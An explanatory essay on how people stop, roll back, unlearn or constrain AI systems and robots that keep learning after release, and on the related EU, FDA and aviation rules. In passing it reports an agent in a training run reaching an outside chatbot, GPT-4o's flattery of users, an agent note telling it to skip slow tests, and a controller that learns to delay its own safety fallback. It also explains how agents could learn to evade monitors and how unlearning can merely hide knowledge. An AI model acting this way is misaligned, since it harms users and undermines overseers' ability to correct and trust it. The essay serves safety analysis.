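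The safety standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218-1, requires manufacturers to publish stopping times and distances. The manual for the UR5, a small arm made by Universal Robots, gives them for a category 0 stop at full speed, with the arm fully extended and carrying its maximum load of 5 kilograms. The base joint takes 0.24 seconds to stop and turns another 18 degrees. The shoulder joint takes 0.53 seconds and turns another 40 degrees, which moves the tip of the 85-centimetre arm about 60 centimetres after braking starts.

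Someone may also be walking towards the arm. Safety engineers usually assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second, so the sensor has to react when the person is at least this far away:

distance = 1.6 × (sensor time + stopping time) + distance the arm travels before it stops

If the sensor takes 0.1 seconds to respond, the person covers 1 metre before the UR5's shoulder stops. The robot's tip covers 27 centimetres before braking and 60 centimetres while braking, so the total is about 1.9 metres, before any allowance for measurement error. If the tip moves at 25 centimetres per second, the usual limit when a person is teaching an industrial robot by hand, the same calculation gives about 27 centimetres. Running a robot slowly after it has learned something new is therefore an easy way to make the protective stop more effective.

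### Why a walking humanoid can't simply be switched off

An arm bolted to the floor stays in place when its brakes engage, but a humanoid needs its motors running to stay balanced. A category 0 stop, which cuts power to the motors immediately, therefore makes it fall. A rigid pole 1.7 metres tall, released 5 degrees from vertical, takes about 1.2 seconds to hit the ground, and its top lands at about 7 metres per second. A humanoid would fall differently because its knees would buckle, but a heavy one would still land on whatever was next to it.

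A category 1 stop is safer, because the robot can finish its step and crouch or sit before the power goes off. But it takes longer, and the robot has to stay balanced until then. If the fault is in the learned policy that balances the robot, the stop depends on that faulty policy. A separate balance controller that doesn't learn would avoid this problem, if it could still recover the robot's balance from the position it was in.

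*SafeFall* (Meng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that reduces the damage to a humanoid robot when it falls. A small network predicts from the robot's movements when a fall has become unavoidable. A separate control policy then takes over and turns the body to land on its sturdier parts. On a Unitree G1, which is about 1.3 metres tall, this cut the peak contact force by 68 per cent compared with unprotected falls and prevented 99 per cent of collisions involving vulnerable parts such as the head and hands. The training reward measured damage to the robot, so it did not teach the robot to avoid a child standing nearby.

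### Halting a model

Unlike a robot, software can't fall over when it is stopped, and in principle a company can stop it by no longer computing its output. The difficulty is finding and reaching every computer that is running it. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk* on 18 November 2026. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, a central system of the same name halts a research model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. The system covers all the models running in the company's research, including those in training and evaluation, and if it fails, their output stops too. The 35-second figure applies to research jobs and not to the version of ChatGPT that customers use.

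The 35 seconds also exclude the time people need to notice a problem and decide what to do, which can be far longer. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) describes an incident during a training run on 20 September. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the agent first reached an outside chatbot, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but didn't. Staff stopped it manually about two and a half hours after the alert.

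A deadline for the decision would help. SecurityWeek described monitoring rules under which staff must pause an activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that an alert is false. With that deadline and a 35-second halt, the September run would have ended about 43 minutes after the agent's first successful query, instead of about 2 hours and 40 minutes. Detection and deliberation would still have taken most of those 43 minutes.

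### Pausing a service: Waymo's freeway rides

A company can often pause the risky part of a service long before it can repair the fault. On 5 November 2026, three of Waymo's driverless taxis drove into a construction zone on a California freeway. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. California barred the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, and Waymo stopped offering freeway rides in all its markets that day (ABC News, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, 2026). Rides on city streets continued, and so did freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

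Waymo filed two recalls on 19 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). One concerned cars that failed to respond properly to police officers directing traffic, and Waymo had already completed the software update for that problem on 6 November. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and Waymo still had no fix for it on 30 November, according to Rivers's *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Each recall appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles.

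The pause took effect quickly once ordered, but it came up to six weeks after the first reported incident. Rivers reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from them, so the correction came in time for this fault, though construction workers had been at risk throughout.

Waymo had already tried to stop its cars from driving into construction zones. Similar incidents in May led to a nationwide pause and corrective measures, and freeway rides returned gradually from late July (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). The cars then drove into construction zones again. Waymo's fix for passing stopped school buses may have failed too, since Claims Journal reports that most of the violations came after the company said it had deployed the fix. Nothing in these reports suggests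 that the cars learned either fault in use, but they do show that the response time can't end when a company announces a fix, because the behaviour may not have stopped.

Both November recalls concern software, and Waymo can update its cars remotely. A physical recall is the slowest correction, but it is necessary when a machine can't receive an update or its body needs repair, for example after a robot has learned to move in a way that wears out a brake. A 2011 review by the US Government Accountability Office found that about two-thirds of recalled vehicles had been repaired within 18 months. A household robot that learned a dangerous behaviour would need to be stopped remotely long before its owner could send it back.

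### ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025

The best-documented rollback of behaviour learned partly from users' approval involved GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. In April 2025 an update made it sycophantic, meaning it flattered and agreed with people too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI published two accounts of what went wrong.

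The first, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). In that post, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The second, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May with a more complicated explanation. The update had added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons and changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so their ratings probably made the problem worse.

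Before the release, a few of OpenAI's expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they weren't checking for sycophancy, and none of the tests required for release measured it. The model scored well on other tests, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. OpenAI released the update because of those results and later called this the wrong decision. Measuring whether users like a model is a poor test for flattery, because flattery makes a model more likeable.

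| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete |
| Sunday 27 April | The problem is clear to OpenAI, which changes the model's standing instructions late that night |
| Monday 28 April | The rollback begins |
| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete, after about 24 hours |

OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem and two more to restore the old model everywhere. Changing the model's instructions reduced much of the harm within hours, which was possible because the instructions are separate from the weights. OpenAI says the full rollback took a day because it had to keep the service stable and avoid causing new faults. An ordinary programming error can be much quicker to correct. In July 2025, a faulty code change disrupted two of the company's services for about 20 and 35 minutes before engineers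 reversed it, according to OpenAI's *High error rates in gpt-4.1-mini API and ChatGPT Search* (2025). This is partly because a failed request produces an error message, which makes it easier to notice than a flattering answer that looks like a successful one.

OpenAI trained and tested the GPT-4o update before releasing it as a new version, and the model's weights stayed the same while people used it. This made the rollback easier, because the company knew exactly which version to restore. If the model had been learning continuously from its conversations, it might have become more flattering gradually, and no single release would have marked the start.

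The number of people affected is unknown, but ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The rollback on the Tuesday came too late to help anyone who had made an impulsive decision on the Saturday.

### Choosing a version to restore

If a faulty system has been updating every few hours, engineers have to find the last version without the fault. They can test the middle version of the suspect period, then the middle of whichever half contains the change, and so on. A tool that updates every hour and a half produces 112 versions in a week, and seven tests are enough to search them. If each test needs 3,000 attempts of 20 seconds, one robot arm would take about five days to run all seven, while 96 such arms could do it in about an hour and a quarter. The method works only if the fault stayed in every version after it first appeared. It works badly for gradual drift, because no single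 version introduces the fault.

The company can restore a very old version immediately and move to a newer one when the tests are complete, though it would lose more useful learning in the meantime. Oxford AIGI suggests requiring detailed logs of what a model has learned since release, which would narrow the search and help investigators work out whether the original training or later learning had caused the harm.

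### What a rollback leaves behind

A rollback discards good learning together with bad. AgiBot's phone-packing fleet went from 79.2 to 98.3 per cent success in a day. If the robots had also learned that day to swing too close to people, restoring the morning's policy would remove the dangerous swing but make failed attempts about 12 times as common. A factory manager might be tempted to keep the newer policy running while engineers looked for a better solution. Nguyen and colleagues found a trend towards small, reversible modules, which would reduce this loss when the bad habit is in a separate module.

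The recordings from which the robots learned the habit also remain. Engineers have to find and remove the harmful examples before training resumes, which can take longer than the training itself. The fleet's 9,834 attempts add up to roughly 400 hours of video, most of it labelled "success". A program could search for moments when an arm came near a person, but someone would first have to know to look for them.

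Some copies may not receive the rollback. In the 16-robot experiment by Wang and colleagues, an old policy could presumably have reached a robot as fast as a new one did, typically in 38 seconds. But a robot without a network connection can't receive the old policy and may keep working. Suppose that, of the 1,000 household robots with a careless grip in the earlier example, 980 get the correction within an hour and 20 are offline for a week. After the decision to roll back, those 20 would together break more than three times as many extra glasses as the other 980.

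Memory files cause a similar problem, because restoring a model's earlier weights doesn't change the notes an agent has saved. If one of those notes says to skip slow tests, the older model will read it and skip them too. Copies of the note may also exist in a colleague's copy of the project, in a backup, or in a summary the agent later wrote in different words. If the notes are stored on users' own machines, the company may be unable to delete them at all.

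Finally, the reward may still favour the behaviour. Cursor stopped Composer from making broken tool calls by changing how it rewarded them. If Cursor had instead gone back to an earlier checkpoint and trained it with the old reward, the model could have learned to make them again. After its rollback, OpenAI also planned to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction and to test for sycophancy before release.

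### Unlearning: removal or concealment

Unlearning is an attempt to remove one thing from a model's weights while leaving everything else alone. It would avoid most of the drawbacks of a rollback if it worked. A simple version trains the model to minimise

−(error on what it should forget) + λ × (error on what it should keep)

The minus sign rewards the model for getting the unwanted material wrong, and λ sets how strongly the training protects the rest. A run of 500 gradient steps takes about 12 minutes at 1.5 seconds per step, the earlier estimate for a small robot model on eight data-centre chips.

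But the formula measures only what the model produces, so a model can satisfy it by keeping a piece of knowledge out of its answers without losing the knowledge. Results published in 2025 suggest that this usually happens. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that 16 steps of further training could undo the best unlearning methods of the time. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that training one kind of model on 10 unrelated examples restored most of the supposedly removed abilities. This matters especially for a system that learns in use, because its ordinary updates might bring the behaviour back without anyone intending it.

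Compressing a model can also restore knowledge it was trained to forget. Developers often store weights with fewer digits so that a model fits on a smaller computer, such as the one inside a robot. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that models kept on average 21 per cent of the knowledge they were supposed to forget, and that this rose to 83 per cent when the weights were reduced to 4 bits. Unlearning usually changes each weight only slightly, to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can cancel such a small change. For example, if unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.54, both values round to 0.5, so the compressed model has the same weight as if unlearning had not changed it.

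Evidence from 2026 supports the same conclusion. Bakman and colleagues deliberately altered models, and one harmless update then made those models reveal facts they seemed to have forgotten. Large robot models also kept much of the knowledge behind skills they had apparently lost, and a dangerous skill may survive in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues point out that a robot needs to forget some things when its surroundings change. However, nobody can yet control precisely what these systems forget.

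More thorough methods exist, but they are much slower. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) first applied ordinary unlearning, then damaged a copy of the model with random noise and trained that copy to imitate the unlearned model's answers. Those answers no longer show the unwanted ability, so the copy is less likely to pick up any of it that remains hidden in the unlearned model. In tests on small models, the copy was nearly as robust as a model retrained from scratch on clean data, and the method took 60 to 80 per cent of the computation.

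Retraining on data without the unwanted material is the most reliable option. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed texts related to biological weapons before training language models with 6.9 billion weights. The models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on such texts, whereas 16 steps could undo unlearning. For a deployed robot, the equivalent would be to restore a checkpoint from before onset and retrain it without the harmful examples. This is feasible only if the company has kept the checkpoint and a usable record of the data.

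These experiments mostly concern facts and abilities that a language model learned in its original training. A habit that a robot picked up last week may be easier to remove because less later learning has built on it, but there is little evidence either way. Engineers can check whether unlearning removed a behaviour by teaching it again to a test copy of the system. If the copy learns it much faster than a version that never had it, the unlearning only hid the behaviour. A hidden behaviour may be tolerable in a system whose weights will never change again, but it makes switching learning back on risky because the system could quickly relearn it.

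## Restricting or forbidding learning after release

Stopping, rolling back or retraining a system takes time, and some harms happen too quickly for any of these to prevent them. If a household robot learns to pour from the wrong bottle, the first wrong drink may kill someone before anybody notices that the robot's behavior has changed. Protection against such harms has to be in place before the system starts to learn. Developers can limit what the system does, regardless of what it has learned, or they can limit the learning itself. The strictest limit on learning is to freeze the system at release, and researchers disagree about whether that makes it safer.

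### A safety controller that doesn't learn

In the Simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha set out in 2001, a complicated controller does the work and a simple one stands by to take over. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, describe how this can protect a learning system. One of their examples is a motorised cart that has to balance a pole:

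1. Before learning starts, engineers design a simple fallback controller. They calculate a region of positions, speeds and pole angles from which it can always recover.
2. While the cart runs, a monitor computes a safety margin, which is 1 in the middle of the region and 0 at its edge.
3. As long as the margin stays above a chosen threshold, the learned policy controls the cart.
4. When the margin falls to the threshold, the fallback controller takes over.

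The fallback can perform the task poorly, because it only has to keep the cart within its limits and the pole up. It never learns, so bad data can't change it. The monitor also works without information about what the policy has learned or why, so this kind of intervention avoids the delay that worried Wiener.

### A barrier function with numbers

A control barrier function usually makes smaller corrections. It measures how far the machine is from a limit, and a filter changes the learner's command only as much as it must to keep the machine from approaching the limit too fast. Suppose a cart must stay within 0.5 metres of the centre of its track. If *x* is its position to the right of the centre, the distance left is

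*h* = 0.5 − *x*

and the filter requires that

rate of change of *h* ≥ −*k* × *h*

The number *k* sets how boldly the cart may approach the limit. With *k* = 0.5 per second, the value Cao and colleagues used, the cart's speed towards the limit can be at most half the remaining distance per second:

| Position | Distance left | Highest speed towards the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0.5 m | 0.25 m/s |
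| 0.3 m | 0.2 m | 0.10 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.1 m | 0.05 m/s |
| 0.49 m | 0.01 m | 0.005 m/s |

If the learned policy commands 0.3 metres per second at the 0.3-metre mark, the filter reduces this to 0.1. If the policy commands 0.05, or any speed back towards the centre, the filter leaves the command unchanged. If the policy always pushes towards the limit, the cart keeps getting closer without reaching it. Starting from the centre, the cart is 18 centimetres from the limit after two seconds and about 3 millimetres from it after ten.

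The example assumes that the cart can change speed instantly, but a real cart needs room to brake. With *k* = 5, the filter would allow 1 metre per second with 20 centimetres left, but a cart that brakes at 2 metres per second squared needs 25 centimetres to stop from that speed, so no command could keep it inside the limit. Engineers therefore have to include the speed in the barrier, for example by subtracting the braking distance from *h*. If the position sensor can be wrong by 2 centimetres, they also have to move the limit inward by the same amount.

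Such details can make the filter fail in practice. In simulations by Cao and colleagues, an unprotected learner broke the cart's limits 74 times on average during training, and a learner with a barrier filter broke them 44 times. Near the limit, the filter's calculation often had no solution. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that better tuning might have helped, but the Simplex design had no violations on the same task. The barrier calculation also took about 8 milliseconds per decision. That is fast enough for a cart that gets a command every 20 milliseconds, but not for the hand controllers of the jar-opening robot, which run every 5 milliseconds.

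### AutoSafe: blending the two controllers

Sudden takeovers can interfere with learning. While the fallback is in control, every dangerous command from the learned policy has the same result, so the policy can't learn which commands were worse. Cao and colleagues showed this by training the learner to hold the cart up to 20 centimetres from the centre while the fallback kept pulling it back. With a Simplex switch, takeovers became less frequent at first but stopped declining after about 20,000 steps.

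Their alternative, AutoSafe, mixes the two controllers' commands:

command = (1 − λ) × learner's command + λ × fallback's command

The fallback's share, λ, depends on the safety margin *m*:

λ = ( e^(*p*(1 − *m*)) − 1 ) / ( e^*p* − 1 )

In the middle of the safe region λ is 0, and at the edge it is 1. The number *p* determines how late the fallback takes effect. With *p* = 5, its share is 8 per cent when half the margin is left and 36 per cent when a fifth is left. The mixing also shrinks the random variations that the learner uses to explore, so the cart explores less as it nears the edge.

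In a simulated quadcopter task, an unprotected learner broke the limits about 2,400 times, a learner with a Simplex switch 50 times and AutoSafe never. AutoSafe also did the task far better. But when the fallback took full control only at the edge of the safe region, AutoSafe averaged one violation, because the engineers had calculated the region from a simplified model.

The researchers also ran AutoSafe on a real cart and pole. A Raspberry Pi, a small, inexpensive computer, controlled the cart 50 times a second, and a workstation periodically sent it an updated policy. Over three runs, the cart operated safely, got better at the task and relied less and less on the fallback. This is evidence that the method works outside simulation, but on a simple system. Four numbers describe the state of a cart and pole, while describing the state of a humanoid in a kitchen takes many more.

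AutoSafe learns *p* along with everything else, up to a maximum of 25, and *p* rose when the fallback interfered with the task. At the maximum, the fallback's share is under 1 per cent, instead of 36 per cent, when a fifth of the margin is left. The system can therefore learn to postpone its own safety controller, although it can't prevent that controller from taking over fully at the edge.

Developers can also build the limit into training, so that the policy learns to respect it. Nguyen and colleagues describe a Unitree G1 humanoid that learned in this way to climb stairs and avoid obstacles without a separate filter. This is convenient for a robot that stops learning at release. If the robot keeps learning, later updates could weaken its ability to respect the limit, as they can weaken any other skill.

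### LiSA: a guardrail that learns from reports

All these controllers prevent harms that engineers can describe using positions, speeds and forces. They can't stop a robot from putting drain cleaner beside the soft drinks, because each movement is harmless on its own. Someone or something has to judge what the action means. Software agents often have a guardrail for this, a separate model that allows or refuses each request or action.

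A fixed guardrail doesn't include local rules, such as which colleagues may see a client's insurance details. *LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) keeps the guardrail's weights fixed and changes only its memory. When users report a wrong decision, a larger language model turns the report into a general rule in plain language. If similar cases have had different right answers, the system writes narrower rules. If no stored rule applies to a new case, the system relies on the original guardrail alone.

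The guardrail may use a general rule only when confidence in the rule is high enough. LiSA calculates a cautious estimate of the rule's reliability from how often later feedback supported or contradicted it. Simple accuracy would give a perfect score to any rule with no contradictions, whether it had one confirmation or 20. If LiSA's estimate is set so that there is a 10 per cent chance that the true reliability is lower, the rule with one confirmation scores 0.32 and the rule with 20 scores 0.90.

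Kim and colleagues simulated several days of use on three sets of test cases about privacy and harmful actions. Their measure runs from 0 to 1 and gives equal weight to cases that the guardrail should allow and cases it should refuse. The fixed guardrail scored 0.818 and LiSA reached 0.962. When a fifth of the reports had the wrong label, LiSA reached 0.917 with the confidence requirement and 0.854 without it.

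These wrong labels were random, but the users who attacked Tay were coordinated, and a group that repeatedly confirmed the same false rule could raise that rule's score. LiSA can also learn rules that allow what the original guardrail would have refused, so the fixed guardrail doesn't set a minimum standard. A company can require more evidence for permissive rules than for restrictive ones, but that setting doesn't apply to the narrower rules, which are given to the guardrail regardless of how much evidence supports them. For the most serious harms, a company would need some refusals that no learned rule can override.

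### Five layers of checks on an update

Nguyen and colleagues arrange the safeguards for a self-changing humanoid in five layers:

1. A **trust region** limits how far one update can move the robot's state.
2. A **verification gate** tries the changed robot in a simulator or world model before the change reaches the real one.
3. A **monotonicity constraint** rejects any update that makes a protected safety skill worse.
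4. An **alignment check** compares the robot's objectives with what its operator and users want. This matters most when the robot writes its own rewards, which no person may have read.
5. A **human envelope** lets people pause learning and restore an earlier state, and it makes some components unchangeable, such as a tested walking controller.

An update has to pass the first four layers in order. The quick checks come first, so that changes that are obviously too large are rejected before simulation. The human envelope applies throughout, even after an update has taken effect.

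Nguyen and colleagues know of no humanoid system that explicitly enforces the monotonicity constraint. Without it, the kitchen robot that gets better at cooking but forgets to pause for hands could pass the other checks. The constraint may go unenforced partly because it is hard to apply when test results are noisy. Suppose the robot pauses in 99 per cent of trials with a rubber hand, and testers spend 100 minutes running 300 trials after each update. If they reject any update with seven or more failures, they will wrongly reject about 3 per cent of harmless updates and accept about a fifth of those that lower the rate to 97 per cent. More trials would reduce both errors but slow the learning further.

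The constraint must also allow useful forgetting. After a technician fits a new gripper, the robot should discard what it learned about the old one, including how it used to stop. Developers should therefore require that the robot avoid hurting a person's hand, but let the movements it uses to do so change.

Nguyen and colleagues suggest shrinking the trust region when the robot's predictions are uncertain. With the new gripper, the robot could make only small corrections to its grasp at first and larger ones once its predictions improved. However, an outdated body model can make the robot overconfident and the simulator's check unreliable.

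Limiting how much each update can change a system doesn't limit the total change. If every update may change up to 1 per cent of its decisions, 33 updates in a week could change up to a third of them.

### Staged rollout and removable modules

A staged rollout gives an update to a few machines before the rest. In the earlier example, a careless grip spread to 1,000 household robots and led to an expected 9.6 extra broken glasses in 48 hours. If the company had first sent the update to only ten robots for those 48 hours, the expected number would have been about 0.1.

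But a stage small enough to prevent most of the damage may also be too small to reveal the fault. Ten robots have only a 9 per cent chance of breaking at least one extra glass in 48 hours, so the company would probably approve the update. It would take three weeks on average for one extra glass to break, and a system that updated every five hours would produce about 100 newer versions in that time. Staged rollout works well against common faults, but to catch rare ones the company has to roll out updates slowly or create the dangerous situation on purpose.

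Storing an update in a small module on a frozen core makes it easier to remove, but even a module with few weights can change how the whole robot behaves. Oxford AIGI proposes a stricter division, in which stable components hold the safety behaviour and separate "plastic" components learn. Current language models lack this division because the same weights hold both skills and refusals. A robot comes closer to it when its stopping controller runs as separate software that the learner can't modify.

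### The case for freezing

Freezing a system avoids most of these difficulties. Its test results still apply to the system people use, and an attacker can't teach it anything permanent.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* adds that safety measures now have a "last-mover advantage". Developers train a model, teach it to refuse dangerous requests, test it and release it, and its weights then stay fixed. If the model keeps learning after release, the last changes come from its use, and they can undo what the developers did.

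The essay describes three consequences of losing this advantage. First, tests before release could become less informative, because an agent's memory after months of work contains long chains of connected events that testers would find hard to imitate realistically. Second, filtering the training data could give less protection. The *Deep Ignorance* experiments showed that removing texts about biological weapons from a model's training makes it hard to teach the model about them later. But an agent that learns on the job could study such texts after release, and a malicious user could present them one at a time, which would be harder for a filter to recognise than a whole dataset. Third, using one model to monitor another could become harder, because an agent that learned from the monitor's verdicts would in effect be trained to get past it.

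Freezing a model's weights doesn't fully secure the developers' last-mover advantage, because users still give the model new information through the context window, and agents can change through the notes they keep. If a system does keep learning, developers can regain the advantage by repeating some safety training each day, but only until the system learns again. Still, a frozen system can't accumulate harmful changes in its weights, which makes it much easier to correct.

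### The case against freezing

Behdin and colleagues reply that fixed policies "are not a viably safer alternative". They argue that because the world changes, a fixed policy either degrades unsafely or needs people to intervene, and both carry risks. Even an industrial arm that repeats one movement becomes less accurate as its joints wear. In their simulation of a pendulum whose joint slowly rusts, a fixed policy eventually fails as friction builds up, while a policy that keeps learning maintains its performance. They add that a learning system could adapt to new safety rules without developers training a new one from scratch.

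This objection is strong against leaving a system alone for years, but weaker against freezing it and maintaining it regularly. A technician can recalibrate a worn arm, and a company can retrain a policy, test it and release it again. Behdin and colleagues object that people then decide when and how the system improves, which wastes feedback. If a machine can injure someone, human control over that decision may justify some lost performance.

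Whether a frozen robot or one that keeps learning is safer depends largely on how quickly people can correct a bad update. Suppose a newly trained warehouse robot causes one injury per 100,000 hours. If it is frozen, its accuracy declines and that rate rises by one each month, so with retraining every six months the rate averages about four. Now suppose the robot learns every week and stays at the original rate, except that one update in 1,000 introduces a fault that causes 1,000 extra injuries per 100,000 hours. If people take a week to remove each fault, the faults add an average of about one injury per 100,000 hours, for a total of about two, and the learning robot is safer. If they take ten weeks, the total is about 11, and the frozen robot is much safer.

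Behdin and colleagues limit their claim to systems that receive a trustworthy reward signal after release. A factory can check a robot vacuum cleaner's work with many instruments, but in a home the robot gets only occasional feedback, and a failing sensor could teach it the wrong thing. They also recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy in case the system misbehaves. These conditions bring their position closer to the cautious one than it first appears. Cursor's autocomplete meets the conditions fairly well, because users react within seconds and a bad suggestion does little damage. A robot that cares for a frail person at home meets almost none of them.

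### Bounded and readable learning

Instead of freezing a system or letting it learn freely, developers can allow learning that is bounded and readable. Learning is bounded if there is a limit on how far the system can move from the version that testers examined. It is readable if people can see what the system has learned, for instance because it stores its lessons as text. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* argues that the risks are much worse when learning is neither bounded nor readable. If an agent's lessons are stored as text, a filter can examine what it kept as well as what it saw, and developers can delete its memories if it drifts too far.

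Harmful learning can go unnoticed even when it is stored as readable text. Shao and colleagues' coding agent refused far fewer dangerous requests after it had saved useful notes about fixing bugs, and a person reading those notes would have found nothing alarming. Storing what a system learns as text may also be inadequate for the hardest work. The essay quotes the researcher Steven Byrnes, who argues that a model could not invent whole new fields of knowledge, one after another, while keeping all of that knowledge in its context window. If he is right, developers who want such abilities will have a reason to let the weights change.

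Oxford AIGI suggests a drift limit, which would require a deployed model to stay within a measurable distance of its tested state and trigger a new evaluation if it goes further. The company could measure this distance by replaying 10,000 recorded situations after each update and counting how many decisions differ from those of the tested version.

The choice of situations matters as much as the limit. If the kitchen robot encounters a hand once in 1,000 actions, only about ten of the 10,000 recordings will contain one. The robot could stop pausing for hands altogether and still be well within a limit of 1 per cent, because only 0.1 per cent of its decisions would change. Situations that affect safety therefore need their own, much stricter limit. Oxford AIGI acknowledges that none of its proposals is fully developed, and nobody has established how much drift is safe.

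Companies can also let a system learn in private and release frozen snapshots. The essay describes it as plausible that AI companies will do this with their most powerful learning agents, releasing a new snapshot as often as they can test one thoroughly. Customers would get most of the general improvements, and every version they used would have passed its tests. They would lose learning specific to them, such as how one family likes its kitchen arranged. A company could supply those details through readable notes while keeping the weights fixed.

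### What the European Union's AI Act allows

Nguyen and colleagues point out that existing standards are meant for machines with fixed, certified behaviour. Some newer laws do mention systems that keep learning, and they generally allow the learning if the manufacturer has planned for the changes.

The main requirements of the EU's 2024 AI Act apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or control safety functions in products. If a high-risk system continues to learn after release, Article 15(4) requires its developers to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. This rule addresses the problem of a recommender that learns from preferences it helped to create, but it does not limit how fast a system may learn.

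Article 43(4) requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the rules, after any "substantial modification". Changes that a system makes by learning don't count if the provider specified them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation. A company that declared that its system would adapt to new accents, for example, could let it do so without a new assessment, but the exception would not cover a skill that nobody had foreseen.

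These duties don't apply yet. The European Union postponed them through an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), partly because the technical standards were late. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), the law took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the high-risk obligations were due to start. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products.

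Systems already on the market before the relevant date generally have to comply with the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026) explains. It is unclear whether months of learning would count as such a change. The Act also requires providers to monitor their systems after release, partly to deal faster with risks from systems that continue to "learn", according to a recital reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu.

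### Machines, medical devices and aircraft

Robots in the EU will mostly fall under the Machinery Regulation. The amendment (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*) took machinery out of the AI Act's direct high-risk regime. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.

The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, is due to apply from 20 January 2027 and covers machines with "self-evolving behaviour". Manufacturers must assess the foreseeable hazards of a machine's intended evolution. The control system must not make the machine act beyond its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. The regulation also forbids changes to settings or rules during the learning phase if they could lead to a hazardous situation. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation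 2023/1230* notes that the essential safety requirements apply in full even though standards covering AI are not yet available.

These rules come closer than the AI Act to the timing condition, but they require manufacturers to make correction possible without setting a maximum time for it. The term "defined task" may also be hard to apply to a household robot marketed on owners' ability to teach it new tasks.

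In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a medical device together with a predetermined change control plan, a power Congress gave it in 2022. Under FDA guidance from 2024, the plan should describe the changes the manufacturer intends to make and how it will develop and test each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as the device keeps its intended use. The plan can cover updates that the software makes automatically and updates that differ between hospitals. For example, a program that finds tumours in scans could adapt to a new scanner if each version passed the agreed accuracy test, but it could not start to diagnose a different disease.

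This is the clearest legal version of bounded learning, because the manufacturer has to design the tests before the system changes. How well it protects patients depends on whether those tests measure the right things. If a plan checked only average accuracy, an update could pass even though it made the program worse for a small group of patients.

Aviation regulators are more restrictive. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers only systems that finish learning before they enter service. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety separates "learned" AI, which stays fixed in use, from "learning" AI, which continues to change, because they need different methods of safety assurance. Neither document gives manufacturers a way to certify a system that learns new behaviour in flight. The 2026 EU amendment requires the Commission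 to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account in more of its aviation rules, but leaves certification with the existing authorities.
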